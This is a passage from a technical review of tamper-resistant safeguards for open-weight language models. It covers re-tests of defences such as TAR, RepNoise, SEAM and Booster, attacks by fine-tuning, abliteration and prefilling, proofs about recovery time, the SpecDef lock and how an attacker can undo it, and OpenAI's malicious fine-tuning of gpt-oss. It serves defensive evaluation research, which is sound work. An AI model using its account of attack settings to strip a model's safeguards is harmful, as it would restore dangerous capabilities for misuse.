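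| Learning-rate schedule | Not tested | Attacks consistently restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour | Text meant to contain no hazardous knowledge restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Question format | Not tested | Accuracy before any attack rose from about 25% to over 45% in the first version, but not in the second |

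The original model answered about 71% of the hazardous questions correctly. In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some starting points and failed from others, although models with TAR resisted better than models with no safeguard.

This inconsistency is a serious weakness, because an attacker can simply try again. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

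$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 30% chance of success per run, a single test would probably make the defence look sound, but at least one of five runs would break it 83% of the time. Even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% per run.

In some failed attacks on TAR, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate more gradually, the spike in loss largely disappeared and the attack succeeded, without noticeably more computation. TAR's protection may therefore depend partly on training being unstable at the start. SEAM's self-destruction depended on the learning rate in a similar way.

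Changing the training data tests whether the defences had removed anything. If a model has really lost some knowledge, training on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. The RepNoise result is strong evidence that the ability was still there, because the 100 examples contained no harmful questions or answers. The TAR result is less clear because the text came from a collection that TAR's developers had used to preserve other skills, and they later found many biology-related examples in their own training text for this purpose. Some of the recovery could have come from such examples.

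### The developers' reply, and what the new version cost

TAR's developers released a second set of weights after cleaning their training text, and at their request Qi and colleagues used this version for most of the results. It no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed. But both versions had lost far more general ability than the original paper's tests had shown:

| Percentage | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
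|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fully answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU answers are single letters, so the scores didn't reflect most of this damage. The second version also gave nonsensical replies to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. On 100 harmless biology questions, average perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second. This false trigger occurs without any fine-tuning, and a biology student would encounter it immediately.

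TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, also narrowed their claim. Qi and colleagues had tested a claim that TAR resisted as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but in the abstract of their 2025 paper the developers claim "hundreds of steps". They still conclude that TAR is the first method to hold up under the attacks they considered. This is compatible with the re-tests, since TAR resisted most of its developers' attacks but failed against some very similar ones. The developers also thank several of the re-testers for discussions.

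The dispute is partly about how to summarise results. In the version the re-testers examined, only 2 of the 28 attacks on the biology model used LoRA, which both teams found could get past the safeguard, so LoRA results counted for just 7% of the average.

### A systematic search for the strongest attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for settings that break a safeguard. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two were benign fine-tuning, six were harmful fine-tuning, and one manipulated the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing any weights. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. The team kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version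 of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% of its starting value.

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so larger models were no safer. Some very small models scored lower after tampering, but mainly because their harmful answers were vague and unconvincing.

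Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. Only two differed noticeably from the ordinary model:

- CRL, which trains a model to group harmful prompts together internally, lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model.
- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Guessing gives 10%.

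The size of TAR's benefit depends on which automatic judge grades the answers. A second judge gave it an average score of 0.41 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model. TAR was also meant mainly to withhold knowledge about weapons, not to produce refusals. The CRL result is more credible than most negative findings because two of CRL's developers helped write *TamperBench*.

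The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons linked to safety, made almost no difference to the two chat models. On Llama models, two other defences reduced MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% but left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. To check for errors in their rebuilt defences, the team tested most of them against milder attacks. Their version of Booster, for example, reduced harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-2-7B. They could not get RSN-Tune to work even with its developers' code.

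These defences used their published default settings, which may be unfair to methods meant for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The tuned Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Neither defence helped against the full-strength LoRA attack, where every score was at least 0.82. Booster could still be useful in a fine-tuning service that limits training length and screens out most harmful examples.

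### Why lost ability matters in judging self-destruction

When the search maximised harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of a Qwen3-8B model with no self-destruct mechanism fell from 59% to 18%. A tester who saw the same drop in a protected model could easily have attributed it to the safeguard rather than to an overly aggressive attack. Such a drop is evidence of self-destruction only if an undefended model keeps its capabilities under the same attack.

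A limit on lost ability also reflects an attacker's freedom to make many attempts and keep the best result. If 39 of 40 attempts make a self-destructing model produce gibberish but the fortieth produces a capable model that obeys harmful requests, the safeguard has failed, because the attacker can keep the fortieth. SDD failed in this way on both chat models. Among versions that kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro score, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. SDD's developers had seen a large loss of general ability under attack, but they had not searched for settings that would avoid it.

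However, the limit is flawed because it is measured from the protected model rather than the original. The TAR model started at 18%, so a tampered version scoring 16.2% would still count as having kept its abilities, even though it would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a capable assistant. *TamperBench* may therefore overstate how badly TAR failed, but only because TAR had already weakened the model so much before release.

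### Fifteen defences and four models of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a common reason for these failures. They sorted fifteen defences into four templates according to how the training loss represents a future attacker:

| Template | What the developer trains for | Examples | Where protection may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Refusals that survive small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, LoX | Changes larger than those in training |
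| Information removal | Activations that carry nothing useful for harmful answers | RepNoise | Once further training rebuilds the information |
| Look-ahead | Good behaviour after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks longer than the simulation |
| Coupling | Harmful progress that damages other skills | SEAM, SDD | Once training weakens the link |

The first template protects against the worst change δ within a fixed set Δ, and the third looks at the model θ′ that a simulated attack would produce:

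$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{align}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{align}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$$

Here L_align is the loss for ordinary safe and useful behaviour, L_c is the capability loss, and R is a penalty on the attacked model. The method is a form of anchoring if R penalises a loss of refusals, and a form of self-destruction if R penalises continued usefulness. TAR and CTRAP can therefore use the same template for opposite purposes.

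Zloczower and colleagues argue that each template covers a limited attacker, and that nothing maintains the protection after release. With enough training, the weights move outside the region that the developer prepared. This is a good reason to expect the protection to fail, but it doesn't prove that it will. Protection can last for many more steps than the developer simulated. MLAC simulated 16 steps and withstood 1,000 on its one small task.

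### What happens when the attacker keeps training

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four chat models and ran one simple attack for longer than usual. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. They also attacked an undefended copy of each model the same way.

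In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 hardly counts as a broken defence, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to the final score, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and 0.528 for the undefended one. Scores from this study look lower than those in *TamperBench* partly because it used a different judge and different questions.

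The results for individual defences varied more, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, release → end | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

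The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attacked model lost some ability, but it was far from the collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause. On Qwen3, the model defended with VAA became more harmful but scored close to guessing on ability, so the attacker gained little.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget, and it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But the protected model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so honest users would have had a much less capable model. It is unclear why VAA worked so much better on Zephyr than on Qwen3.

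Each run used only one random seed. This hardly threatens the overall finding, because 72 runs are unlikely to go in the same direction by chance. The exception is less secure, because Zephyr might have failed under repeated attacks, as TAR did, or under an attack longer than three epochs. The attack used one dataset, and none of the six defences relied on information removal. The team adapted one defence from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals, which it wasn't designed to do. They also chose the settings for four of the defences partly with the same 600 questions they later used to measure general ability.

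### Attacks that involve no training

A safeguard that harmful fine-tuning triggers will stay inactive if the attacker doesn't fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this possibility with abliteration and with prefilling, which means starting the model's answer for it. Prefilling had a modest effect on larger models, but abliteration was very effective. The table shows the share of harmful requests that protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered:

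| Safeguard | After fine-tuning on 10% harmful data | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |

SEAM's developers had already reported its weakness to abliteration. The fine-tuning result is more surprising, because in the developers' tests on another model, SEAM held harmfulness to 9.5 when 20% of the data was harmful. That protection did not carry over to the tests by Kuo and colleagues, who trained SEAM on different data and attacked it for 20 epochs. They may therefore have built a weaker version or mounted a stronger attack.

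In the abliteration tests, Kuo and colleagues edited each eight-billion-parameter model in up to 96 ways and counted a request as answered if any edited version complied. This could inflate the rates, because an automatic judge that wrongly calls 1% of safe replies harmful has a 62% chance of making at least one such error in 96 independent tries. However, SEAM still answered most requests when fewer versions were tried. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails with a different judge, it answered 73% with all 96 versions, 70% with ten chosen beforehand and 58% with one. TAR's results are much less consistent. Its rate on BeaverTails was 26% in that experiment and 83% in the one above, and the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same search on another test set. TAR may resist abliteration better than SEAM, but these figures are too inconsistent to establish by how much.

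Abliteration barely affected general knowledge. It lowered SEAM's MMLU score from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the self-destruct mechanism did not activate. The undefended model scored 68.0%; SEAM had therefore already lowered the score by five points before any attack. This loss is larger than SEAM's developers reported on their tests but much smaller than the damage to mathematical ability that Token Buncher's developers found. TAR scored 47.4%. Both safeguards also made the model refuse 2% to 3% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the original.

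The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates abliteration during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited copy. On Llama, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but left that of fine-tuning at 76.8%. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43.0% for fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced successful abliteration from 93% to 49%, but mistaken refusals rose from zero to 11%. ART is another look-ahead defence, so a different kind of edit might get around it.

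*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms the general problem in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining hostile instructions with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, as did removing refusal from the models' internal activations. A safeguard may still resist fine-tuning, as claimed, but fine-tuning is only one of the options open to someone who holds the weights, and often not the easiest.

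### A single score for the whole attack

With so many measurements, it is tempting to reduce each model to one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose the tamper resistance integral, which multiplies safety S by general ability C at each point in an attack of T steps and averages the result:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong. The multiplication penalises a model that becomes safe by becoming useless. Measuring every 100 steps shows whether a defence fails early or late.

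The team ranked eleven models over four attacks of 500 steps each. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, came first with 0.358. TAR came last with 0.145 (the paper also gives 0.161). Its safety averaged 0.917 and its general ability 0.144. The safety score means TAR answered only about 8% of hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so it was probably failing to produce valid answers.

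The ranking is less informative about tamper resistance than its name suggests. For example, two undefended models might keep the same scores throughout the attack, one answering 70% of both hazardous and general questions correctly and the other 50% of both. Their integrals are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the weaker model looks more resistant although neither has a safeguard. The average also hides the point at which the model is most useful to an attacker, which matters most because the attacker can stop training there.

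Small differences in score between models also mean little. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, while a newer, undefended Llama scored 0.316. Changing the batch size of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that difference. The integral is useful for spotting a collapse like TAR's, but the separate curves for safety and ability are more informative.

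### What a sound test would measure

The failures above suggest a better way to express resistance, as the smallest budget that gives an attacker what they want. Using the notation of the opening section, with U for general ability and θ₀ for the original model, this budget is

$$B^*(\theta)=\min\big\{b:\ M(a(\theta))\ge\tau\ \text{and}\ U(a(\theta))\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,U(\theta_0)\ \text{for some}\ a\in\mathcal{A}(b)\big\}$$

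A tester would estimate B* for both the protected model and an undefended reference. If the undefended model becomes harmful and capable after 20 steps and the protected one after 400, the safeguard has multiplied the attacker's work by 20. But 400 steps may still cost only a few dollars, so the absolute figure matters too. Measuring ability against the original model avoids the flaw in the 10% limit. But it also lets a developer get a perfect score by ruining the model before release, so the tester must first check that the protected model is still useful.

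The tester should keep increasing the number of training steps until the protected model matches the reference or the tester runs out of money. Zloczower and colleagues use a check from older research on adversarial attacks, doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. If no attack succeeds, the result is a lower bound, such as "more than 3,375 steps". The tester should measure harmfulness and ability together throughout, because a model can be both harmful and useful for a while before it collapses. Attacks that need no training, such as abliteration, take little compute and should come first, since there is little point in measuring resistance to 3,000 training steps if one of them works.

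Testing every setting with many seeds would take a lot of compute. A tester could instead test many settings with one seed, then repeat the strongest attacks with more seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time would take 29 independent runs that all fail. As further precautions, Qi and colleagues suggest using widely tested training software and asking questions in more than one format.

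None of the re-tests was complete. Qi and colleagues repeated seeds but examined only two defences, Hossain and colleagues searched settings without repeating them, and Zloczower and colleagues followed the longest attacks but used a single seed. The largest gap is in benign controls. Several teams checked whether benign fine-tuning made protected models harmful, but none measured whether those models could still learn a legitimate task as well as undefended ones. Such a test should include material close to the blocked subject. For a model protected against misuse in biology, researchers could fine-tune it and its undefended counterpart on the same medical textbooks, with the same seeds, and compare their scores on a medical examination.

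## Mathematical results on what can be guaranteed

Tests can't establish Proud and Fram's second inequality, but a proof could establish it for every attack of a specified kind, including attacks nobody has tried. The results so far show how much a developer would have to assume about the attacker to prove this.

### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what there is to prove. Recovery time is the number of training updates an attack needs to bring the loss on harmful examples down to a threshold ε:

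$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;a)=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{harm}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

Here θ is the released weights, θₜ is the weights after t updates of attack a, and 𝔼 averages over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a proven lower bound on recovery time, which the developer calculates from some property γ of the released model:

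$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;a)$$

The bound holds only for attacks in the family 𝒜, which the developer defines by specifying which weights the attacker trains, with which optimiser and at what learning rates. A certificate of 5,000 updates for plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.00001 does not cover an attacker who uses Adam or a rate ten times higher. The bound also counts only training updates, so it omits changes the attacker makes to the weights beforehand unless the certificate explicitly includes them. A bound of one update provides no information, because every attack needs at least one.

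A successful attack gives an upper bound on recovery time. If a model becomes harmful after 300 updates, its recovery time is at most 300. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs on defended models, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in undefended models, so those defences added little recovery time.

### Same outputs, different speed

Data filtering and unlearning both aim to leave a model without harmful information. Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues show that a model without this information will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

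Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For filtering, the quantities are the harmful dataset and the trained weights; for unlearning, they are the right answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. Complete filtering automatically makes the first measure zero, but that measure covers only the harmful dataset, and permitted texts may teach much of the same subject.

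The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a certificate depends only on the information left in the model at release.
2. Some changes to the weights leave every output the same. They are reversible and neither add nor remove information, so the certificate gives the same number before and after.
3. These changes do alter the gradients, so the same attack can take fewer updates on one version of the model than on another.
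4. The number has to be valid for every version, so it can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is the product ab, which is 1 both at (1, 1) and at (8, 1/8). The gradient of the product is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, a small gradient step with learning rate η changes the output by

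$$\Delta(ab)\approx-\eta\,g\,(a^2+b^2)$$

The sum a² + b² is 2 at the first point and about 64 at the second, so the same small step moves the output 32 times as far. In this tiny model, an attacker at (1, 1) could get the same effect by raising the learning rate 32-fold. In a larger model, rescaling speeds up some weights and slows down others, which changing a single learning rate can't reproduce.

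Another example rules out a general guarantee that the fastest version is slow. Let the input x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the right answer equal x, and let the model's output be ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1 and a loss of zero. If the model also has a second weight, trained only on safe data for some useful task, the example covers complete filtering as well as perfect unlearning. Any certificate based on information alone must therefore allow for recovery in a single update, even when the information is zero.

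The model recovers so fast because the input already contains the answer, and training only has to let it through. A language model's general abilities could play the same role, as CTRAP argued about unlearning.

Recovery time can also depend on the order of the training examples, even when the model keeps all the information. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's answer. Nine safe examples have the answer 0, and one harmful example has the answer 1 or −1. The weight ends at ±0.5 if the harmful example comes last and at about ±0.001 if it comes first. Its sign reveals the harmful answer in both cases, so the information is the same. But if an attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example by the same rule, the loss falls below 0.01 after two updates if that example came last and after three if it came first. In experiments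 on Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the relearned material had come late in training.

### The test on Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then tried rescaling on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained with and without documents on hazardous biology. In each attention head, the model multiplies a query vector by a key vector to compute how much one word should draw on another. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves that product unchanged, so the model's outputs stay the same. The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

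They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP for 293 updates, using plain gradient descent at one learning rate. They ran each test three times, with the examples in a different order each time, and checked accuracy every 25 updates on the training questions and on 100 others.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions | Updates to first reach 60% in training (median) |
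|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling closed the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower to relearn than the filtered one, even though its training data included all the hazardous documents. The paper concludes that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning how the weights represent the model.

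That goes further than the evidence. Training accuracy includes memorised answers, and on questions not used in training, rescaling closed only 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap between the two models. The team didn't try the factor of 8 on the unfiltered model, which might have sped it up as well and restored its lead. The original speed difference of 25 updates was no larger than the interval between checks. The attack was also short, at 293 updates compared with 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests. The paper's discussion does limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget". The experiment shows that a comparison at one learning rate and one scaling can't establish how much filtering slows an attacker.

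*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) reports results that support this. An attack on the filtered model with a version of Adam reached only 47.6% accuracy after 510 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, but passed 60% after about 126 updates at three times that rate.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Two months before the October paper, O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which treats the effect of data curation on tamper resistance as an open problem.

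Rescaling also sped up recovery after unlearning. The team removed two news categories from BERT-Tiny, the kind of small model used in the first self-destruction experiment, and multiplied the query weights by 32. Recovery then took 25 updates instead of 280, with identical outputs. This was a single run. Both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

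### Locking all training through curvature

To guarantee slow recovery, a developer has to limit the progress an attacker can make with each update. One approach uses the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss in a given direction is roughly ½σx², where x is the distance from the minimum and σ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ησ)x, so if η is above 2/σ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

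The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. If the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another, plain gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 0.000002. At a rate of 0.000001, it takes about 4.6 million updates to remove 99% of the error in the flatter direction.

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, proposed using this effect as a lock. The February 2026 paper develops the theory, proving that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the product of several factors, one of which is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix (the most the matrix can stretch a vector). If the other factors aren't close to zero, a developer can raise the curvature by raising that singular value.

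The method, called SpecDef, does this without changing the model's outputs. It multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a large number α, and adds a layer beside each of them to cancel the change. This resembles moving the two-weight model from (1, 1) to (10,000, 1/10,000). Moderate rescaling can speed up learning, but extreme rescaling makes training diverge at ordinary learning rates.

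Rosati and colleagues tested the lock on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning. Without the lock, the model regained 60% accuracy on hazardous biology within 26 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With the lock at α = 10,000, its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed after about 10 to 13 updates, at all five learning rates and in all three runs. Before the attack, the lock had changed general test scores by at most one point, even at much larger values of α. Training on harmful questions and answers was harder to stop. Some runs still produced harmful models at α = 10,000, and every run collapsed only when α was raised to one million.

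These experiments are stronger evidence that the lock slows training than the proof is. The proof establishes high curvature, and the paper then infers slow learning from classical results on gradient descent. Those results give the number of updates that is enough, or the number that the hardest loss of a given type would need. They don't give the minimum number of updates needed for one particular model's loss.

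The lock also assumes a trainer who isn't trying to defeat it. The paper admits that an attacker could merge each altered layer with the one that cancels it. It also proves a more general limit, for networks that meet certain conditions. If M is the largest singular value in a network with n layers, an attacker who adds at most (k − 1)n layers can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

With k = 3, for example, an α of one million falls to 100. Raising α to one trillion would only double the k needed to reach 100, so the defender has to increase the multiplier exponentially for the attacker's required k to grow linearly.

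The team confirmed this on a model with 360 million parameters by applying the lock to every layer. Undoing the lock required making the model about four times larger at α = 100,000 and about ten times larger at α = 10,000,000. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling learning speed can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but can't provide security against a determined attacker.

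### Slowing only harmful training

A bound that slows training on every dataset also slows benign fine-tuning. SpecDef acknowledges this limitation. A customer who fine-tunes a locked model on film reviews should expect the same collapse as an attacker, so every attempt at benign fine-tuning is a false trigger. The lock would suit a publisher who wants people to run a model but never adapt it.

A selective guarantee has to depend on some difference between harmful and benign data. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

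$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{max}}{\sigma_{min}}$$

Under this definition, a model is immunised if κ is much higher for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, κ is no higher for the benign task than it would be on the raw inputs, and the model still performs well at the benign task.

The analysis covers a very restricted attacker. A fixed matrix θ turns each input into features, and the attacker uses gradient descent on a squared-error loss to train a single linear layer on those features. The curvature of the loss is then θᵀKθ, where K measures how much the training data vary in each direction.

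Suppose K has the values 4 and 1 along two directions for the harmful data, and 1 and 4 for the benign data, so both condition numbers are 4. If θ doubles the first feature, the values become 16 and 1 for the harmful data and 4 and 4 for the benign data, so the harmful condition number rises to 16 and the benign one falls to 1. But if the benign data also had the values 4 and 1, both condition numbers would rise to 16. Zheng and colleagues show that when the two datasets' directions line up perfectly, no θ can make one task harder and the other easier. Medical and weapons-related biology may overlap in this way, though nobody has measured this overlap for a language model.

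In a test on house prices, immunisation raised the condition number about 19-fold for the task standing in for the harmful one, and cut it to about a nineteenth for the permitted task. The team also tried the method on two deep image networks, which the theory doesn't cover. In the first network, the condition number for recognising car models rose 2.4-fold and general accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In the second, the condition number rose 7.9-fold and general accuracy rose slightly.

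The analysis does not cover an attacker who retrains θ or one who simply halves the first feature again. A computer can also solve squared-error problems of this kind exactly, without gradient descent.

The guarantee has a further weakness even against the assumed attacker. It rests on the classical bound

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

where w* is the best setting of the attacker's layer and wₜ is the setting after t updates. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so training can be faster than it suggests. In the example with κ = 16, an attacker whose error lies entirely in the steep direction can remove it in one step.

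Nguyen and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the remaining loss, which a certificate requires. The bound is a term that shrinks slowly when κ is large, minus a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths during the attack. To keep the bound high, a developer must make κ large and the harmful gradients small. But those gradients come from models that the attack itself produces, so the developer can't calculate the bound at release. The proof also assumes gradient descent on the full dataset and a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and neither assumption holds for ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

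Their method, BECON, adds approximate versions of both conditions to safety training. In the fine-tuning service setting, with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time after ordinary safety training. Raising the condition number alone reduced this only to 20.1%, while flattening the harmful loss alone reduced it to 10.4%. Doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the protected model with purely harmful data, as someone with the open weights could:

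| Epochs of harmful training | TAR: harmful answers | RepNoise: harmful answers | BECON: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON delays the attack but doesn't stop it, as the team acknowledges. Higher learning rates also shortened the delay.

Immunisation mostly preserved the model's ability to learn benign tasks. After fine-tuning, the immunised model's accuracy was 93.5% on film reviews (93.9% without immunisation), 88.5% on news topics (84.1% without), and 16.0% on school mathematics (18.2% without). These experiments show that a method can slow some harmful training without slowing all training, but the lower bound doesn't cover benign data. The three tasks also leave out the overlapping data for which Zheng and colleagues predict the most trouble.

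Huang and colleagues' Gradient Immunity comes closest to an absolute guarantee. The layers below its gate have an infinite recovery time, but only while the attacker leaves the gate in place and no harmful example gets past it.

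## Evidence from released models and commercial services

No proof covers every attack, and developers who release powerful models have relied on simpler measures than self-destruction or anchoring. OpenAI attacked its own model to estimate how dangerous others could make it, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and Anthropic limited certain kinds of help on its own service. These models are far larger than most of those in the experiments, and customers use them. But the developers decided what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't compare the models with copies that lack the safeguards.

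### gpt-oss: a developer attacks its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

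The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, o3 was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological ability available from open-weight models, but the team judged that the increase was not substantial. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

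In the notation of the opening section, OpenAI estimated M, the harmful ability a model has after an attack, and checked that it stayed below a threshold τ. This check does not measure how hard the attack was. A model could lose all its refusals within minutes and still pass if it had no dangerous skill for an attacker to use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's researchers also found one version of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The case for release therefore rested more on the model's limited ability than on any safeguard in the weights.

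A developer is well placed to run a worst-case fine-tuning test because it has more computing power, data and knowledge of the model than almost any attacker. But the result is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, since training methods and browsing tools have improved since August 2025 and people can apply them to the same weights. Published worst-case tests will also tend to be reassuring, because if the fine-tuned model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI might have withheld the weights and had no release to justify.

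The comparison with other open-weight models has a further weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each beat the previous best by two points on a test of hazardous biology, each adds little, but the total gain is 20 points. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns of this kind of accumulation. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem.

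### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material

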